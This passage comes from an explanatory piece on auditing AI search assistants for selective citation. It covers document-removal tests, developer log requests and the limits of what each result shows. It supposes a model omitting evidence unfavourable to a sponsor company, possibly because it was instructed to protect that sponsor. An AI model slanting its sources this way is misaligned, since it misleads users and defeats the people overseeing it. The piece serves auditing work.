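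The auditor can also check whether the documents affect the answer. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) tested this by removing every document a model had cited and asking the question again. The model's accuracy fell by more than 24 percentage points on all three sets of questions, but stayed about the same when the researchers kept only the cited documents. If an auditor removes the uncited adverse documents and the conclusion stays the same, the model probably gave them little weight.

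The auditor requests logs from the developer last because this takes the most time and may require a regulator's authority. The auditor should choose which answers to ask about, since a developer could select favorable logs. For each answer, the useful records are the search queries, every page retrieved, the system's instructions and any list of blocked websites. With these, the auditor can find the step at which the adverse pages dropped out.

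### What the auditor may claim

Each stage supports a different claim. After finding a shortfall, the auditor can say that the system cited fewer adverse sources than expected from its evidence pool. If the shortfall remains among studies of the same quality, the auditor can say that the system omits sound adverse evidence more often than sound favourable evidence. Only the reversed replay, or a similar experiment, justifies saying that a document's conclusion affects whether the model cites it.

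None of these results shows intent. A model might cite fewer critical studies because its training text rarely cited them, because human raters preferred reassuring answers, or because an engineer told it to protect a sponsor. Any of these causes could produce the same split of 23 to 9. Internal readouts don't show intent either. Assefa and Cho could tell which document their model was using, but that doesn't mean the model was trying to mislead anyone.

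An auditor could therefore write, "In 100 matched tests, the assistant cited a study less often when the study was unfavourable to company A. We do not know why." The report should also give the number of topics tested, the measured false alarm rate, the detection curve and the innocent explanations that the auditor could not rule out. A claim that the company meant to hide the evidence needs a different kind of proof, such as a written instruction, a list of blocked critics or testimony from someone who built the system.
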